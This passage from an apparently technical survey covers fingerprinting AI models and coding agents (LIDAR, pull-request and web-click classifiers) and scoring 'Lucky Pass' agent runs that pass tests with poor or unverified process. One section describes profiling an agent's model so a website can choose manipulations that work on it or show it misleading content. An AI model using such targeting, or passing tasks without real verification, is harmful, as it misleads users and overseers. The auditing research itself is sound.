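The auditor runs all six versions in fresh sessions, and the six runs form one sample. LIDAR converts each sample into 272 numbers. 144 of them describe particular versions, such as whether the agent left its last edit in VERIFY A unchecked. The other 128 are averages and standard deviations over the six runs. For example, if an agent runs 0, 1, 1, 2, 1 and 1 tests, its average is 1 and its standard deviation is about 0.63.

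Fifty-eight of the numbers describe how the agent writes about its work rather than its actions, including whether it reports a successful test and whether the log contains one. LIDAR excludes model names, response times and raw file paths.

The auditor also needs reference samples from a trusted source for every model the test should recognise. The main experiment used 15 per model in each harness, or 90 runs. LIDAR compares a new sample only with references from the same harness, so that differences between harnesses aren't mistaken for differences between models.

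The comparison uses the squared Mahalanobis distance:

d² = (x − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − m)

Here x is the new sample, m is a reference point and Σ is a table of how much the features vary, separately and together, between samples of the same model. A difference counts for more if the feature is normally stable. Suppose a model averages 3 tests with a standard deviation of 1, and 10 file reads with a standard deviation of 4. A sample with 5 tests and 12 reads is two above average on both. If the two features are unrelated, the tests add (2/1)² = 4 to the squared distance and the reads add (2/4)² = 0.25. If they usually rise together, the formula avoids counting the same difference twice.

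LIDAR turns each reference sample into a reference point, then moves it three-quarters of the way towards its model's average to limit the influence of unusual samples. Each model's score combines the distances to all its reference points, giving the nearest ones the most weight. LIDAR then selects the model with the highest score.

The table Σ has 37,128 distinct entries, but the 24 models provide only 15 samples each, or 360 in total. LIDAR therefore estimates one table for all models together and stabilises it with a standard correction called shrinkage. A model whose behaviour varies much more than the others' may fit this shared table poorly.

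### Results with known models

LIDAR's developers tested 24 models from eight families, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. They compared LIDAR with MET and two other tests designed for direct prompts. LLMmap classifies a model's answers to fixed questions, and ZeroPrint measures how answers change when a question is reworded. The table shows how often each test identified the correct model. Random guessing would be correct 4.2% of the time.

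| Harness | LIDAR | MET | ZeroPrint | LLMmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 91.39% | 77.08% | 62.50% | 44.58% |
| OpenHands | 98.89% | 81.25% | 66.67% | 56.67% |
| mini-swe-agent | 96.30% | 66.67% | 41.67% | 56.11% |

LIDAR outperformed MET by about 20 percentage points on average, but by 14 in OpenCode, where the 95% confidence intervals overlap (86% to 96% for LIDAR, 60% to 92% for MET). The developers chose LIDAR's features and settings using OpenCode and OpenHands, then applied them to mini-swe-agent without further tuning. The mini-swe-agent result is therefore the best evidence that LIDAR works in a new harness, once the auditor has collected references in that harness.

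The sample size for that result is unclear, however. The paper lists 15 test samples for each of 24 models, or 360 per harness, but no whole number of correct answers out of 360 gives 96.30%. The figure would fit 208 correct answers out of 216, so the mini-swe-agent test probably used fewer models or fewer samples per model.

The developers also removed one pair of tasks at a time and repeated the test in OpenCode and OpenHands:

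| Tasks used | Features | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All three pairs | 272 | 95.14% |
| Without VERIFY | 219 | 92.36% |
| Without RECOVER | 219 | 91.67% |
| Without RESOLVE | 234 | 88.19% |
| Version A of each pair only | 203 | 87.92% |
| Version B of each pair only | 197 | 90.56% |

Removing RESOLVE lowered the score the most, by 6.94 points, even though more features remained than when either of the other pairs was removed. The number of features therefore does not explain the loss. The last two rows show that six runs work better than three, but the developers did not compare the six runs with three unpaired tasks run twice each, so the benefit of pairing remains unclear.

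### When the model may be unknown

These accuracies, like those from the archive studies, are for closed-set identification, in which the test always picks from a fixed set of models, here the registered ones (those with references). A dishonest service may use a model the auditor has never registered. Open-set identification allows for this by including "unknown" as a possible result.

To test this, LIDAR's developers registered 16 models and left eight others unregistered. They used four of the eight to train a detector that decides whether a sample is close enough to any registered model, and kept the other four for the final test. Known correct acceptance is the share of samples from registered models that LIDAR both accepts and attributes to the right model. False acceptance is the share of samples from unregistered models that it accepts. Balanced accuracy is the average of known correct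 acceptance and the share of samples from unregistered models that it rejects.

| Harness | Known correct acceptance | False acceptance | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 75.83% | 15.00% | 80.42% |
| OpenHands | 70.83% | 11.67% | 79.58% |
| mini-swe-agent | 72.96% | 12.33% | 80.32% |

A test that answered "unknown" every time would score 50% on balanced accuracy, so 80% is more modest than it may appear. LLMmap scored between 26% and 30%, below that baseline, because it classified at least 90% of the samples from unknown models as known. But LLMmap's detector had no unknown models to train on, while LIDAR's had four.

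The false acceptance rates are also uncertain. With 15 samples from each of the four unknown models, 15% is 9 acceptances out of 60, and one unusual model could account for most of them. All four belong to families that also have registered models (GPT, Claude, Qwen and GLM), so the results may differ for a model from a family with no registered models.

### An illustrative audit

The following calculation does not appear in *Who Is Behind the Harness?*. It applies the OpenCode rates to 100 imaginary services, each of which claims to offer a registered model. It assumes that:

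- 90 services are honest, and 10 use an unknown model
- the auditor takes one sample from each service
- the rates from the experiment apply to these services
- any result other than the claimed model raises an alarm
- an unknown model that LIDAR accepts passes as the claimed model.

| | Services | No alarm | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90 | 68.25 | 21.75 |
| Unknown model | 10 | 1.5 | 8.5 |
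| Total | 100 | 69.75 | 30.25 |

About 30 services trigger an alarm, and only 8.5 of those alarms, or 28%, are correct. If LIDAR always classified the accepted unknown models as something other than the claimed model, all ten dishonest services would trigger an alarm, but still only 31% of alarms would be correct. A pass is more informative than an alarm in this example, since about 98% of the services that pass are honest, compared with 90% of all services.

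The share of alarms that are right depends heavily on how common substitution is. If half of the 100 services used an unknown model, 78% of the alarms would be right. An alarm about a reseller with a poor record is therefore more likely to be right than the same alarm about a service with no history of problems.

A stricter detector would not help in the original example. With a different split of the calibration data, LIDAR's false acceptance fell to 2.5% on average, but correct acceptance fell to 58.75%. At those rates, many more honest services would fail, so only 21% of the roughly 47 alarms would be right.

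Repeating the test could help more. If the errors were independent, 58% of the services that failed twice would be using an unknown model. But an honest service that fails once is probably more likely to fail again, because some models are persistently hard to recognise.

Yan and colleagues report better open-set rates for their multiple-choice questions. With 20 known and 5 unknown models, they identified 94.7% of known samples and rejected 89.9% of unknown ones. In the same imaginary audit, about 65% of alarms would be right. But they appear to have measured these rates by querying the models directly, and an agent's instructions could change the rates.

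### Limits of the test

LIDAR needs a harness that the auditor knows and controls. Its developers have not tested it on services that keep the harness on their own servers, where the auditor would have neither matching references nor a complete log.

An honest service may also change its settings. In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3.5-27B in nine legitimate configurations, for example with reasoning switched off or with a different system prompt. Each of the six existing identification tests they tried wrongly flagged the honest service in at least one configuration. They make the same criticism of LIDAR, which registers each model in a single configuration, but LIDAR was not among the six tests.

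Some legitimate changes to settings altered the agent's behaviour more than some changes to the model did. The median distance from the default configuration was 4.6 to 13.5 for three legitimate configurations, but only 1.7 to 3.1 for three modified versions of the model, including a quantised copy. An auditor who widens the tolerance enough to accept the legitimate configurations will therefore miss these modified models.

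Lu and colleagues instead collect references for every permitted configuration and reject the service's claim only if no single one fits all the evidence. For Qwen3.5-27B, this reduced the false accusation rate from 68.6% to 1.4%. The same approach might work for LIDAR, but it would take 810 runs for each model and harness (nine configurations at 90 runs each).

LIDAR also assumes that one model serves the whole sample. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) uses "dilution" to describe a service substituting another model for only part of its traffic. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that no single response can reveal dilution. If a service used a substitute for one run in five at random, about 26% of LIDAR's six-run samples would contain no substituted run. Targeted rerouting would be even harder to detect. A request to fix `is_blank` is unlikely to trigger OpenAI's cyber monitors, so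 LIDAR could correctly recognise GPT-5.3-Codex without revealing that GPT-5.2 would handle a later security task.

LIDAR was tested against some simple disguises on six models. Instructions to hide the model's identity left its accuracy at 100% in OpenCode and reduced it from 97.22% to 91.67% in mini-swe-agent. The tests did not cover deliberate imitation, and a cheaper model that imitated the expected model's behaviour well enough could defeat any behavioural fingerprint.

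### Watermarks and cryptographic proof

A watermark is a signal that a provider or model owner deliberately inserts into a model's output. In an agent, it may be a slight preference between actions that achieve the same result. The owner can later look for this signal to establish where a run came from. LIDAR needs no inserted signal because it uses patterns already present in the model's behavior. A watermark does little to protect customers from substitution, since the provider controls it and, as Cai and colleagues note, may use the same one for several models.

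Stronger evidence has to come from the computation itself. In a zero-knowledge proof, the provider proves mathematically that a particular model produced an answer, without revealing the model's weights. Cai and colleagues report that this method is still very slow for large models. They consider trusted execution environments more practical. These are protected areas of a processor that produce a signed statement, called an attestation, identifying the code and weights that are running. The customer then has to trust the hardware manufacturer instead of the provider.

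In a test of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this protection reduced throughput by 2.88% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15.38% with one. The slowdown may differ for the much larger models behind most coding agents. The provider also has to install suitable hardware and give customers a way to check the signed record against the advertised model. A behavioural test doesn't need the provider's cooperation, because a customer can run it through an ordinary account.

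## Identifying agents from pull requests and web clicks

When a stranger submits code written by an agent, the project maintainer usually sees only the pull request, not the agent's searches, failed edits or test runs. The pull request has a title, a description and one or more commits, each with its own message. A website's owner sees only an agent's clicks, scrolls and key presses on the site's pages, and the time between them.

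Many agents sign their work. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) describes three kinds of signature: a dedicated account, a fixed text such as "Generated by Replit" in the commit message, and a suffix that developers add to their own author name. But according to *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), the submitting account is an unreliable sign of agent authorship, partly because some agents work under the user's login. Users can also change or remove signatures. Claude Code lets them replace its attribution with any text, and Cursor lets them turn its attribution off (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, *Agent or Human?*, 2026).

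### A score of 97.2% on GitHub

*Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, 2026) tested whether a classifier can identify which agent wrote a pull request. The study used 33,580 pull requests by five agents from the public AIDev dataset and represented each with 41 features, such as the length of the description and the number of commits. The classifier, trained on four-fifths of the pull requests, identified the agents behind the rest with an F1 of 97.2%.

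F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. When the classifier named Claude Code, it was right 82% of the time (precision), but it found only 57% of Claude Code's pull requests (recall), so

F1 = 2 × 0.82 × 0.57 / (0.82 + 0.57) = 0.67

The 97.2% is an average weighted by the number of pull requests. OpenAI Codex, one of the easiest agents to recognise, made 65% of them. A program that always answered "Codex" would score 51% on the same measure. If all five agents count equally, the classifier's average is about 89%.

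In a classifier that separated Codex from the other agents, the most important feature was the share of commit messages with more than one line, which accounted for 67.5% of the total feature importance. For Claude Code, the most important feature was the density of conditional statements in the code, at 27.2%.

### Signatures that look like habits

Ghaleb took the first of these features to mean that Codex writes long, detailed commit messages. *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026), a later study of the same pull requests, found the opposite, with a median Codex commit message of 35 characters. A feature's importance measures only how much it helps the classifier, and an unusually low value can help as much as a high one.

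Signatures also inflated the share of commit messages with more than one line, because a line such as `Co-Authored-By: Claude` turns a one-line message into a longer one. When Ghaleb removed them, the average share fell from 84% to 28% in Devin's pull requests and from 55% to 2% in GitHub Copilot's. The first study does not report removing signatures, so part of what it measured as writing style was probably the agents' signatures.

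AgenTag removes signature lines, then tool links and template text, and finally any remaining mention of the agent's name. The table compares the first study with AgenTag's results from titles, descriptions and commit messages:

| Agent | Pull requests | First study, F1 | AgenTag, signatures left in | AgenTag, signatures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,793 | 99% | 99.2% | 98.3% |
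| GitHub Copilot | 4,967 | 99% | 98.5% | 97.1% |
| Devin | 4,822 | 94% | 94.5% | 87.8% |
| Cursor | 1,540 | 85% | 83.2% | 73.9% |
| Claude Code | 458 | 67% | 71.7% | 44.6% |
| Weighted average | 33,580 | 97.2% | 97.3% | 94.7% |

The weighted average barely changes, but Claude Code's score drops by 27 points. AIDev identifies Claude Code's pull requests only by their signature, so a classifier that reads the signature is using the same evidence that produced the label. The 44.6% is the better estimate of how recognisable Claude Code is without the signature.

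Researchers disagree about what counts as a signature. Copilot opens 97% of its pull requests with a commit called "Initial plan". Ghaleb treats this as a working habit and keeps it in the data, while Horikawa and colleagues remove it as a leftover signature. A classifier could recognise most of Copilot's pull requests from those two words, so the high score for Copilot is weak evidence that it solves problems in a distinctive way.

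A classifier can also identify an agent from the project's template or vocabulary if most of the project's pull requests come from that agent. The first study balanced its training and test sets by agent but does not report using different projects in each. When Ghaleb used different repositories for training and testing, AgenTag's weighted F1 fell from 94.7% to 90.0%, and its unweighted average F1 across the five agents fell from about 80% to 74%. AgenTag therefore keeps most of its performance on new projects, at least for the common agents.

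### Text about the change and the code itself

Ghaleb also compared the parts of a pull request on a more balanced sample, with at most 2,500 pull requests per agent and signatures removed:

| Information used | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|
| Title and description | 82.5% |
| Commit messages | 77.1% |
| Title, description and commit messages | 89.0% |
| Added code | 58.9% |
| 41 numerical features | 84.7% |
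| All text and numerical features | 90.9% |
| All text, numerical features and added code | 90.7% |

Random guessing would score roughly 20%, so the code does contain some information about the agent. But adding the code to the text and numerical features did not improve the result. In studies of human programmers, by contrast, code style was the main clue to authorship. Ghaleb suggests that agents all produce conventional code and differ more in how they describe it.

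The test may underestimate how well code identifies an agent, because AgenTag used only the first 4,000 characters of added code and general-purpose encoders that Ghaleb had not trained for this task. Still, three encoders and a set of hand-chosen code features all gave weak results.

### Agent work labelled as human

A maintainer may first want to know whether an agent wrote the change. AIDev labels 6,618 pull requests as human, but Ghaleb found explicit signs of AI help in 334 of them, or 5.0%. The true share is probably higher, since developers who hide their use of an agent leave no such signs.

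AgenTag separated human from agent pull requests with an F1 of 89% on a sample with equal numbers of each. Its F1 was 81% when it used only titles and descriptions and was tested on repositories outside its training data. It also gave high scores to many of the pull requests mislabelled as human. Among the "human" pull requests that it rated more than 90% likely to be an agent's work, 39.1% contained an explicit sign of AI help, although AgenTag did not have access to those signs.

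In practice, agents often do much less than half of the work. Horikawa and colleagues collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 repositories and tested their detectors on the most recent 2.7 million, of which agents had signed 5.9%. With signatures hidden, the best detector had an AUC of 0.859, which is the chance that it ranks an agent's commit above a human's. Its precision was only 33.2% and its recall was 49.7%.

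In a batch of 1,000 commits at these rates, agents wrote 59. The detector flags about 88 commits, 29 by agents and 59 by humans, and misses the other 30 agent commits. Some of the flagged commits counted as human may be unsigned agent work, which would make the real precision higher, but nobody knows by how much.

The detector relied mostly on message length and change size. In a typical repository, the median Claude Code message had 73 words and the median human message had 10. When Horikawa and colleagues compared only commits of similar size from the same repository, programming language and month, the AUC for Claude Code fell from 0.860 to 0.600, where 0.5 is chance. A developer could probably avoid much detection by telling the agent to write short messages, though neither study tested this.

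Detectors also have trouble identifying agents missing from their training data. When Horikawa and colleagues trained the same type of detector without data from Claude Code, its AUC for Claude Code's commits was 0.524, barely better than chance.

### Enforcing disclosure rules

Many open-source projects ask contributors to name the AI tool they used and explain how much it helped, according to *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026). One project, picoclaw, requires contributors to declare each pull request fully AI-generated, mostly AI-generated, or mostly human-written. A detector that classifies changes only as "agent" or "human" cannot check such a declaration, because many changes combine AI and human work.

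Horikawa and colleagues describe a dispute in which the maintainer of a media player closed a pull request because it looked AI-generated. The pull request changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The contributor replied that AI had only autocompleted code. The commits had no signature, and the available evidence did not settle who was right.

If a detector has a precision of 33%, a project that rejects every commit it flags will mostly reject human work. Detector scores are more useful for deciding which changes to review or which contributors to ask about agent use. Horikawa and colleagues recommend that agents record their authorship when they make a commit, since detectors cannot recover a removed signature.

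### Clicks on a web page

Website owners can identify browsing agents more accurately under controlled conditions. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) recorded seven browsing products, about 1,000 times each, and 56 students on three tasks: booking a flight, shopping and using a forum. Typing, scrolling and mouse movements could be used to tell the products and humans apart with an F1 of 99.9%. Browser attributes, such as screen size and fonts, gave an F1 of about 82%.

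Many of the clues come from the product's code rather than its model. ChatGPT Agent pasted text with the Windows shortcut even when its browser reported a Mac. Skyvern's source code inserts long text directly, except for the last 20 characters, which it types 10 milliseconds apart. A small change to the code could remove such a clue. The training and test data came from the same three tasks, so accuracy may be lower on ordinary websites.

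Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, tried to identify the model instead. They ran 14 models in the same harness, on two sets of questions to answer from Wikipedia and two sets of shopping tasks on Amazon. A script on each page recorded clicks, scrolls, key presses and page changes. The abstract reports an F1 of up to 96% across the 14 models, but this is the score for one model, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite, on one set of tasks. Averaged over all the models, F1 was between 73% and 79%, and it fell sharply under new conditions:

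| Test | Models | Average F1 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same set of tasks as in training | 14 | 73–79% | 7% |
| Other tasks on the same website | 14 | 41–56% | 7% |
| Other website | 14 | 26–30% | 7% |
| Same harness as in training | 6 | 80–83% | 17% |
| Other harness | 6 | 10–21% | 17% |

A website owner can partly solve this by collecting more examples. Training on both harnesses together restored average F1 to between 74% and 81%.

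Open-set identification, which allows for unknown models, was weaker, and results varied by model. Lugoloobi and colleagues left each model out of training in turn and measured how well the classifier separated that model's sessions from those of known models. Most AUCs were above 0.60, and the best was 0.84, for GPT-5.4. Seed-2.0-Lite, one of the easiest models to recognise when it was included in training, scored below chance on three of the four sets of tasks. Its behaviour probably resembled a known model's closely enough to be classified as known.

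### How much of the fingerprint is timing

Timing features were the most useful for identifying a model, such as how long it waited before its first action and how much its pauses varied. When Lugoloobi and colleagues added random delays between actions, a classifier trained on normal sessions did much worse. After they retrained it on delayed sessions, it recovered most of its accuracy by relying more on where the agent clicked and which keys it used.

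Timing also depends on the computers that run the model. In this study, nine models ran on the researchers' own machines and five through outside services, so some differences in speed may reflect the hosting. To check this, Lugoloobi and colleagues changed the serving software for three models. Timing features alone still gave an F1 of 80–85%, and action features alone gave 70–73%, compared with 33% by chance. The researchers did not vary the hardware or its location, so moving a model to faster machines might still change the model's fingerprint.

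### Profiling an agent in order to exploit it

A website owner might use the same methods to identify an agent's model and then attack it. Models fall for different manipulations, so an attacker who knows the model can choose one that is likely to work instead of trying many and risking discovery. Lugoloobi and colleagues also warn that a site could show misleading content only to a chosen model, or design pages that make it use more paid computing time. An auditor who visits with another model would see nothing unusual. The experiments tested only whether models could be identified, not whether these attacks work.

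The attacker needs to record many events to identify an agent reliably. Average F1 was 27% after 10 events, 56% after 50 and 72% after 100. Hiding the fingerprint is difficult if the attacker can adapt. In a test with four models, instructing the agents to follow a standard browsing procedure reduced F1 from 92% to 44%, but F1 rose to 96% after the attacker retrained on sessions with those instructions.

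### What outside traces add to full traces

These studies show that an agent can be recognisable even when its logs are private. But their evidence differs from the fingerprints that Badertdinov and Golubev took from full traces, which describe how often an agent reads, edits and tests, and in what pattern. Suppose one agent reproduces a bug, repairs it and runs the tests, while another guesses the same two-line repair and submits it untested. If their descriptions are similar, their pull requests will look almost the same. If the second agent writes much longer descriptions, a classifier may easily distinguish the two by length, which is unrelated to how they found the repair.

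An agent's writing style can change independently of how it works, since a company can give it a new description template without changing how it repairs code, or replace the model and keep the template. Clicks reveal more about how an agent solves a problem because they show which pages it opened and whether it went back, but the pauses between them also depend on the server. A match on style or timing is evidence about which product or model was involved, but an investigator needs the full trace to learn which files the agent opened or whether it tested its repair.

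## Scoring how well a passing run was carried out

With a full trace, researchers can also grade how well an agent carried out a passing run. Sahoo and colleagues built AgentLens to do this, and they call a run a Lucky Pass if it passes the tests but its process scores poorly.

### A reference built from other passing runs

AgentLens compares a run with other runs that solved the same task. It labels each step as exploration, implementation, verification or orchestration, then merges passing runs into a branching diagram called a prefix tree acceptor. Runs that begin with equivalent steps share a path until they diverge. Two steps are equivalent if, for example, they touch the same function, cover line ranges that overlap by at least 30%, or run similar search commands. AgentLens always leaves the run being scored out of the diagram.

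The following small reference is invented. The task is again to stop `parse_duration` crashing on an empty text, and the reference has nine steps:

- Shared start: search for `parse_duration`, read `durations.py`, read `test_durations.py`
- Branch A: edit `parse_duration`, run `test_durations.py`, run the whole test suite
- Branch B: edit `cli.py` so that it never passes on an empty text, run `test_cli.py`, run the whole test suite.

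Suppose an agent searches for `parse_duration`, reads `durations.py`, edits the function, searches the project for the error message, edits the function again and runs `test_durations.py`, which passes. AgentLens calculates four signals:

- Structural alignment measures how well the run matches the closest path, which is the shared start plus branch A. The run matches four of that path's six steps in order, and four of its own six steps have a match. The harmonic mean of the two shares is 0.67.
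- Set coverage is the share of the whole reference that the run matches, here 4/9, or 0.44. Even a run that followed branch A perfectly would get only 0.67.
- Coherence compares forward moves between phases with backtracks. This run has three forward moves and one backtrack, from implementation to exploration, so it gets 3/4, or 0.75. Blind retries, in which an agent repeats nearly the same action, would lower the value.
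- The temporal profile compares the mix of phases in each third of the run with the reference. Only the last third differs, by a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.31 bits. The average divergence is 0.10, and the signal is 1 − 0.10, or 0.90.

The combined score is

20 × 0.67 + 15 × 0.44 + 30 × 0.75 + 35 × 0.90 = 74

Sahoo and colleagues chose the weights that best separated passing from failing runs in a pilot set of 278 runs on 10 tasks. Their appendix gives a principled and a chaotic example for each signal, which score 0.86 and 0.27 for alignment, 0.80 and 0.20 for coverage, 1.00 and 0.51 for coherence, and 0.92 and 0.38 for timing. The 0.92 appears to be a mistake, because the paper's formula gives 0.98 for the three divergences listed (0.02, 0.03 and 0.01).

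### The score behind the tiers

The combined score does not determine whether a run is a Lucky Pass. For that, Sahoo and colleagues use a different score:

q = 25 × coverage of the closest path + 25 × coherence + 18 × stage completeness + 12 × workflow similarity + 10 × structural alignment + 10 if the run passed

Stage completeness is the share of the reference's phases that the run matches at least once, and workflow similarity compares the order of the phases. The temporal profile is not part of the score q. A passing run is Ideal if q is at least 70, Solid if q is at least 47 but below 70, and Lucky if q is below 47.

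The invented run scores 80 and is Ideal despite its detour. If the agent had stopped after its first edit without testing anything, the run would still score about 72. It would lose 6 points for the missing verification phase but gain 6.25 because its coherence would rise to 1. The untested run does well partly because this reference is short. The solutions in the paper's case studies have between 9 and 53 steps, and a three-step run could match only a small part of most of them. AgentLens may therefore penalise a short, untested run more for being short than for being untested.

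### Lucky Passes across eight models

The data consist of 2,614 runs in the OpenHands harness on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Sahoo and colleagues scored the runs on 47 of those tasks. Of the scored runs, 1,136 passed and 679 failed. Among the passing runs, 229 (20.2%) were Ideal, 785 (69.1%) Solid and 122 (10.7%) Lucky.

| Model | Lucky share of passes | Pass rate | Average q of passing runs | Rank by pass rate | Rank by q |
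|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 87.9% | 66.2 | 1 | 2 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 86.8% | 67.4 | 2 | 1 |
| Opus 4.6 | 18.7% | 77.3% | 56.7 | 3 | 6 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 19.4% | 64.6% | 56.1 | 4 | 7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.2% | 59.9% | 54.7 | 5 | 8 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 15.3% | 45.9% | 58.3 | 6 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.6% | 42.9% | 59.2 | 7 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 34.9% | 63.4 | 8 | 3 |

All eight models change rank, and GPT-4o rises by five places. Some of these changes mean little. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 swap places on gaps of about one point, and their Lucky shares come from one run and two runs. The five lowest quality averages are within five points of each other.

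GPT-4o might have solved only easy tasks, where a clean run is more likely. To check this, Sahoo and colleagues compared the models on the 22 tasks that all eight had solved at least once, and the quality ranking stayed the same. GPT-4o's high rank is still based only on its successful runs, about a third of its attempts.

### Five kinds of Lucky Pass

AgentLens sorts Lucky Passes into five groups with fixed rules:

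| Group | Runs | Description | Runs with no verification | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal and unverified | 19 | At most eight steps and no checks | 100% | 34,000 |
| Brute-force convergence | 42 | Repeated attempts until one works | 40% | 857,000 |
| Incomplete implementation | 41 | Apparently a partial fix | 44% | 162,000 |
| Excessive exploration | 5 | Long, unfocused searching | 20% | 1,377,000 |
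| Divergent but valid | 15 | An unusual approach | 13% | 233,000 |

Opus 4.6 produced 17 of the 19 minimal runs, and GPT-4.1 produced all five cases of excessive exploration. In one of those, GPT-4.1 made a one-line fix to Django, and its tests passed at step 43. The model then kept reading the same folders until step 100, using 2.6 million tokens in total.

The group names imply more than the rules can establish. Nobody reviewed the runs by hand to assign them to groups. A run counts as an incomplete implementation because it overlaps little with the reference, and Sahoo and colleagues ran no extra tests to check whether its fix was partial. The "divergent but valid" group contains every run that matches none of the other rules.

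They also report that 94.3% of Lucky Passes have "missing verification" as a failure reason, but the table shows that only 57 of the 122 (47%) had no verification at all. The higher figure presumably includes runs that did some checking but skipped some of the checks in the reference.

AgentLens found each of its five kinds of waste more often in Ideal runs than in Lucky Passes. For example, 47.6% of Ideal runs and 18.0% of Lucky Passes contained regression loops. Longer runs have more room for such detours. However, when blind retries occurred, they wasted 11.4 steps in Lucky Passes compared with 2.7 in Ideal runs.

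Some Lucky Passes may result from faulty records. One example is a six-step run by GPT-5.3-Codex on a task from the Requests library. According to the case study, the agent wrote a script to reproduce the bug but never edited the source code. Sahoo and colleagues also report no edit in a GPT-4.1 run on the same task. An agent cannot repair code without changing it, so the log or parser missed an edit, the pass label is wrong, or the tests can pass by chance. This task accounts for 16 of the 122 Lucky Passes.

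### Testing the label

The cutoff of 47 comes from the pilot, where a threshold of 46.4 on the combined score best separated passing from failing runs. It was not based on anyone's judgement of what a poor run looks like. Sahoo and colleagues rounded the threshold up and applied it to q, which has different components and includes 10 points for passing. A passing run is therefore Lucky if it earns fewer than 37 of the other 90 points. Their robustness checks do not vary this cutoff, so it is unclear how many runs would change tier if it were 42 or 52.

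The choice of tasks also affects the result. Sahoo and colleagues excluded 13 tasks because each had fewer than five passing runs. These are probably among the hardest tasks, and Lucky Passes could be more or less common in them than in the rest. The exclusions also don't explain all the missing runs. The scored subset has 253 fewer passing runs than the full collection, but 13 tasks with at most four passes each could account for only 52 of them.

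An original solution may score poorly because it differs from the reference. GPT-5.2-Codex reproduced a bug in the documentation tool Sphinx, repaired it and checked the repair, yet its run scored 37 and counted as Lucky because it matched only 11.3% of the reference. Sahoo and colleagues reply that coherence keeps most unusual runs from scoring poorly. They estimate that about 53% of passing runs take an efficient but atypical route, which AgentLens rates as Solid. Removing the 15 "divergent but valid" runs lowered the Lucky share from 10.7% to 9.4% and did not change the order of the models.

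The references may also be biased towards particular models, since three Claude models produced 580 of the 1,136 passing runs. When Sahoo and colleagues left the scored model's own runs out of each reference, seven of the eight models lost points, but the ranking changed little. Models may still gain from resembling others in their family, because Sonnet 4.5, for example, can still be compared with Opus runs. Family resemblance cannot fully explain the ranking, though, since Opus 4.6 is only sixth.

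Other checks support the stability of the ranking more than the exact Lucky share. Adjusting the thresholds for matching steps changed neither. But rebuilding the references from a different selection of passing runs reduced the Lucky share from 10.7% to 8.3%, and removing Lucky Passes from those rebuilt references raised it to 9.2%.

The combined score also separates passing from failing runs, with an AUC of 0.766. A simpler method that finds the most similar single passing run does better, at 0.805, but it does not show where a run left the known routes. Sahoo and colleagues report p = 0.0017 for the combined score and no significant separation for any single signal. Those p-values cannot come from all 1,815 runs, because the best single signal has an AUC of 0.728, which would be highly significant in a sample that large. A score that separates passing from failing runs may still rank the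 passing runs incorrectly.

To be evidence that a success was due to luck, the "Lucky Pass" label would have to predict something that matters, such as a lower chance of success when the agent repeats the task or more hidden faults in its patch. Sahoo and colleagues tested neither possibility, and neither did the training studies discussed below. Researchers could start with the existing data, which contain about five runs per model on each task, and check whether models with a Lucky Pass on a task failed their other attempts more often than models with Ideal runs on the same task. To look for hidden faults, they could run additional tests on the patches, as Wang, Pradel and Liu did for SWE-bench. Until these checks are done, "Lucky" is best understood only as a description of the process.

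### ProcGrep's hand-written scoring rule

Oderinwale scores runs without a reference. Her rule for ProcGrep awards points for actions that she considers good practice:

| Pattern | Points |
|---|---|
| At least two searches or reads before the first edit | +0.10 |
| Any edit | +0.15 |
| A test within five steps of an edit | +0.25 |
| Submission | +0.10 |
| A test before the first edit | +0.10 |
| Five edits in a row | −0.15 |
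| No search or read before the first edit | −0.05 |

The maximum is 0.70. The resulting scores have almost no relationship with pass rates:

| Agent | Pass rate | Process score | Runs credited with a test after an edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless, Claude 3.5 | 40.7% | 0.600 | 100% |
| DARS, DeepSeek-R1 | 47.0% | 0.468 | 86% |
| SWE-agent, Claude 3.5 | 23.9% | 0.447 | 90% |
| SWE-agent, Claude 3.7 (thinking) | 50.7% | 0.397 | 18% |
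| SWE-agent, Claude 3 Opus | 11.7% | 0.384 | 88% |
| SWE-agent, GPT-4o | 19.8% | 0.383 | 97% |
| SWE-agent, GPT-4 | 18.0% | 0.381 | 85% |
| SWE-agent, Claude 4 | 59.0% | 0.345 | 0% |
| Moatless, DeepSeek-V3 | 30.7% | 0.187 | 0% |

Claude 4 has the highest pass rate and the second-lowest process score. Nearly all of its lost points come from testing. If all its runs had received the 0.25 for a test after an edit, it would score 0.595 and rank second, just behind Agentless.

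The 0% for Claude 4 probably means that the parser missed tests run through the shell, not that the agent never tested its edits. The Moatless result strengthens this suspicion, because she credits none of its runs with a test after an edit, yet elsewhere describes testing as a large part of its activity. Checking a sample of Claude 4's logs for test commands after its edits could settle the question.

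The other labels are also doubtful. According to the rule, GPT-4 made its first edit without searching or reading anything in 75% of runs. The parser may have missed the commands that opened files. GPT-4 may also have started by writing a script to reproduce the bug, which is good practice but could count as an edit made without looking.

The choice of patterns matters as much as the parser. Oderinwale wrote two more rules, one that rewards tests and one that rewards a direct route from edit to submission. The same Claude 4 runs score 0.200 under the first and 0.692 under the second. She calls the point values relatively arbitrary and presents the scores as an illustration.

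### Choosing runs for training

When developers distil a larger model into a smaller one, they usually keep every run that passed. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) reports that among one teacher model's passing runs, 7.6% had reached the 100-step limit without finishing normally, and 6.8% of file views showed content the agent had already seen. A student model trained on these runs learns to imitate the unnecessary steps as well as the repairs.

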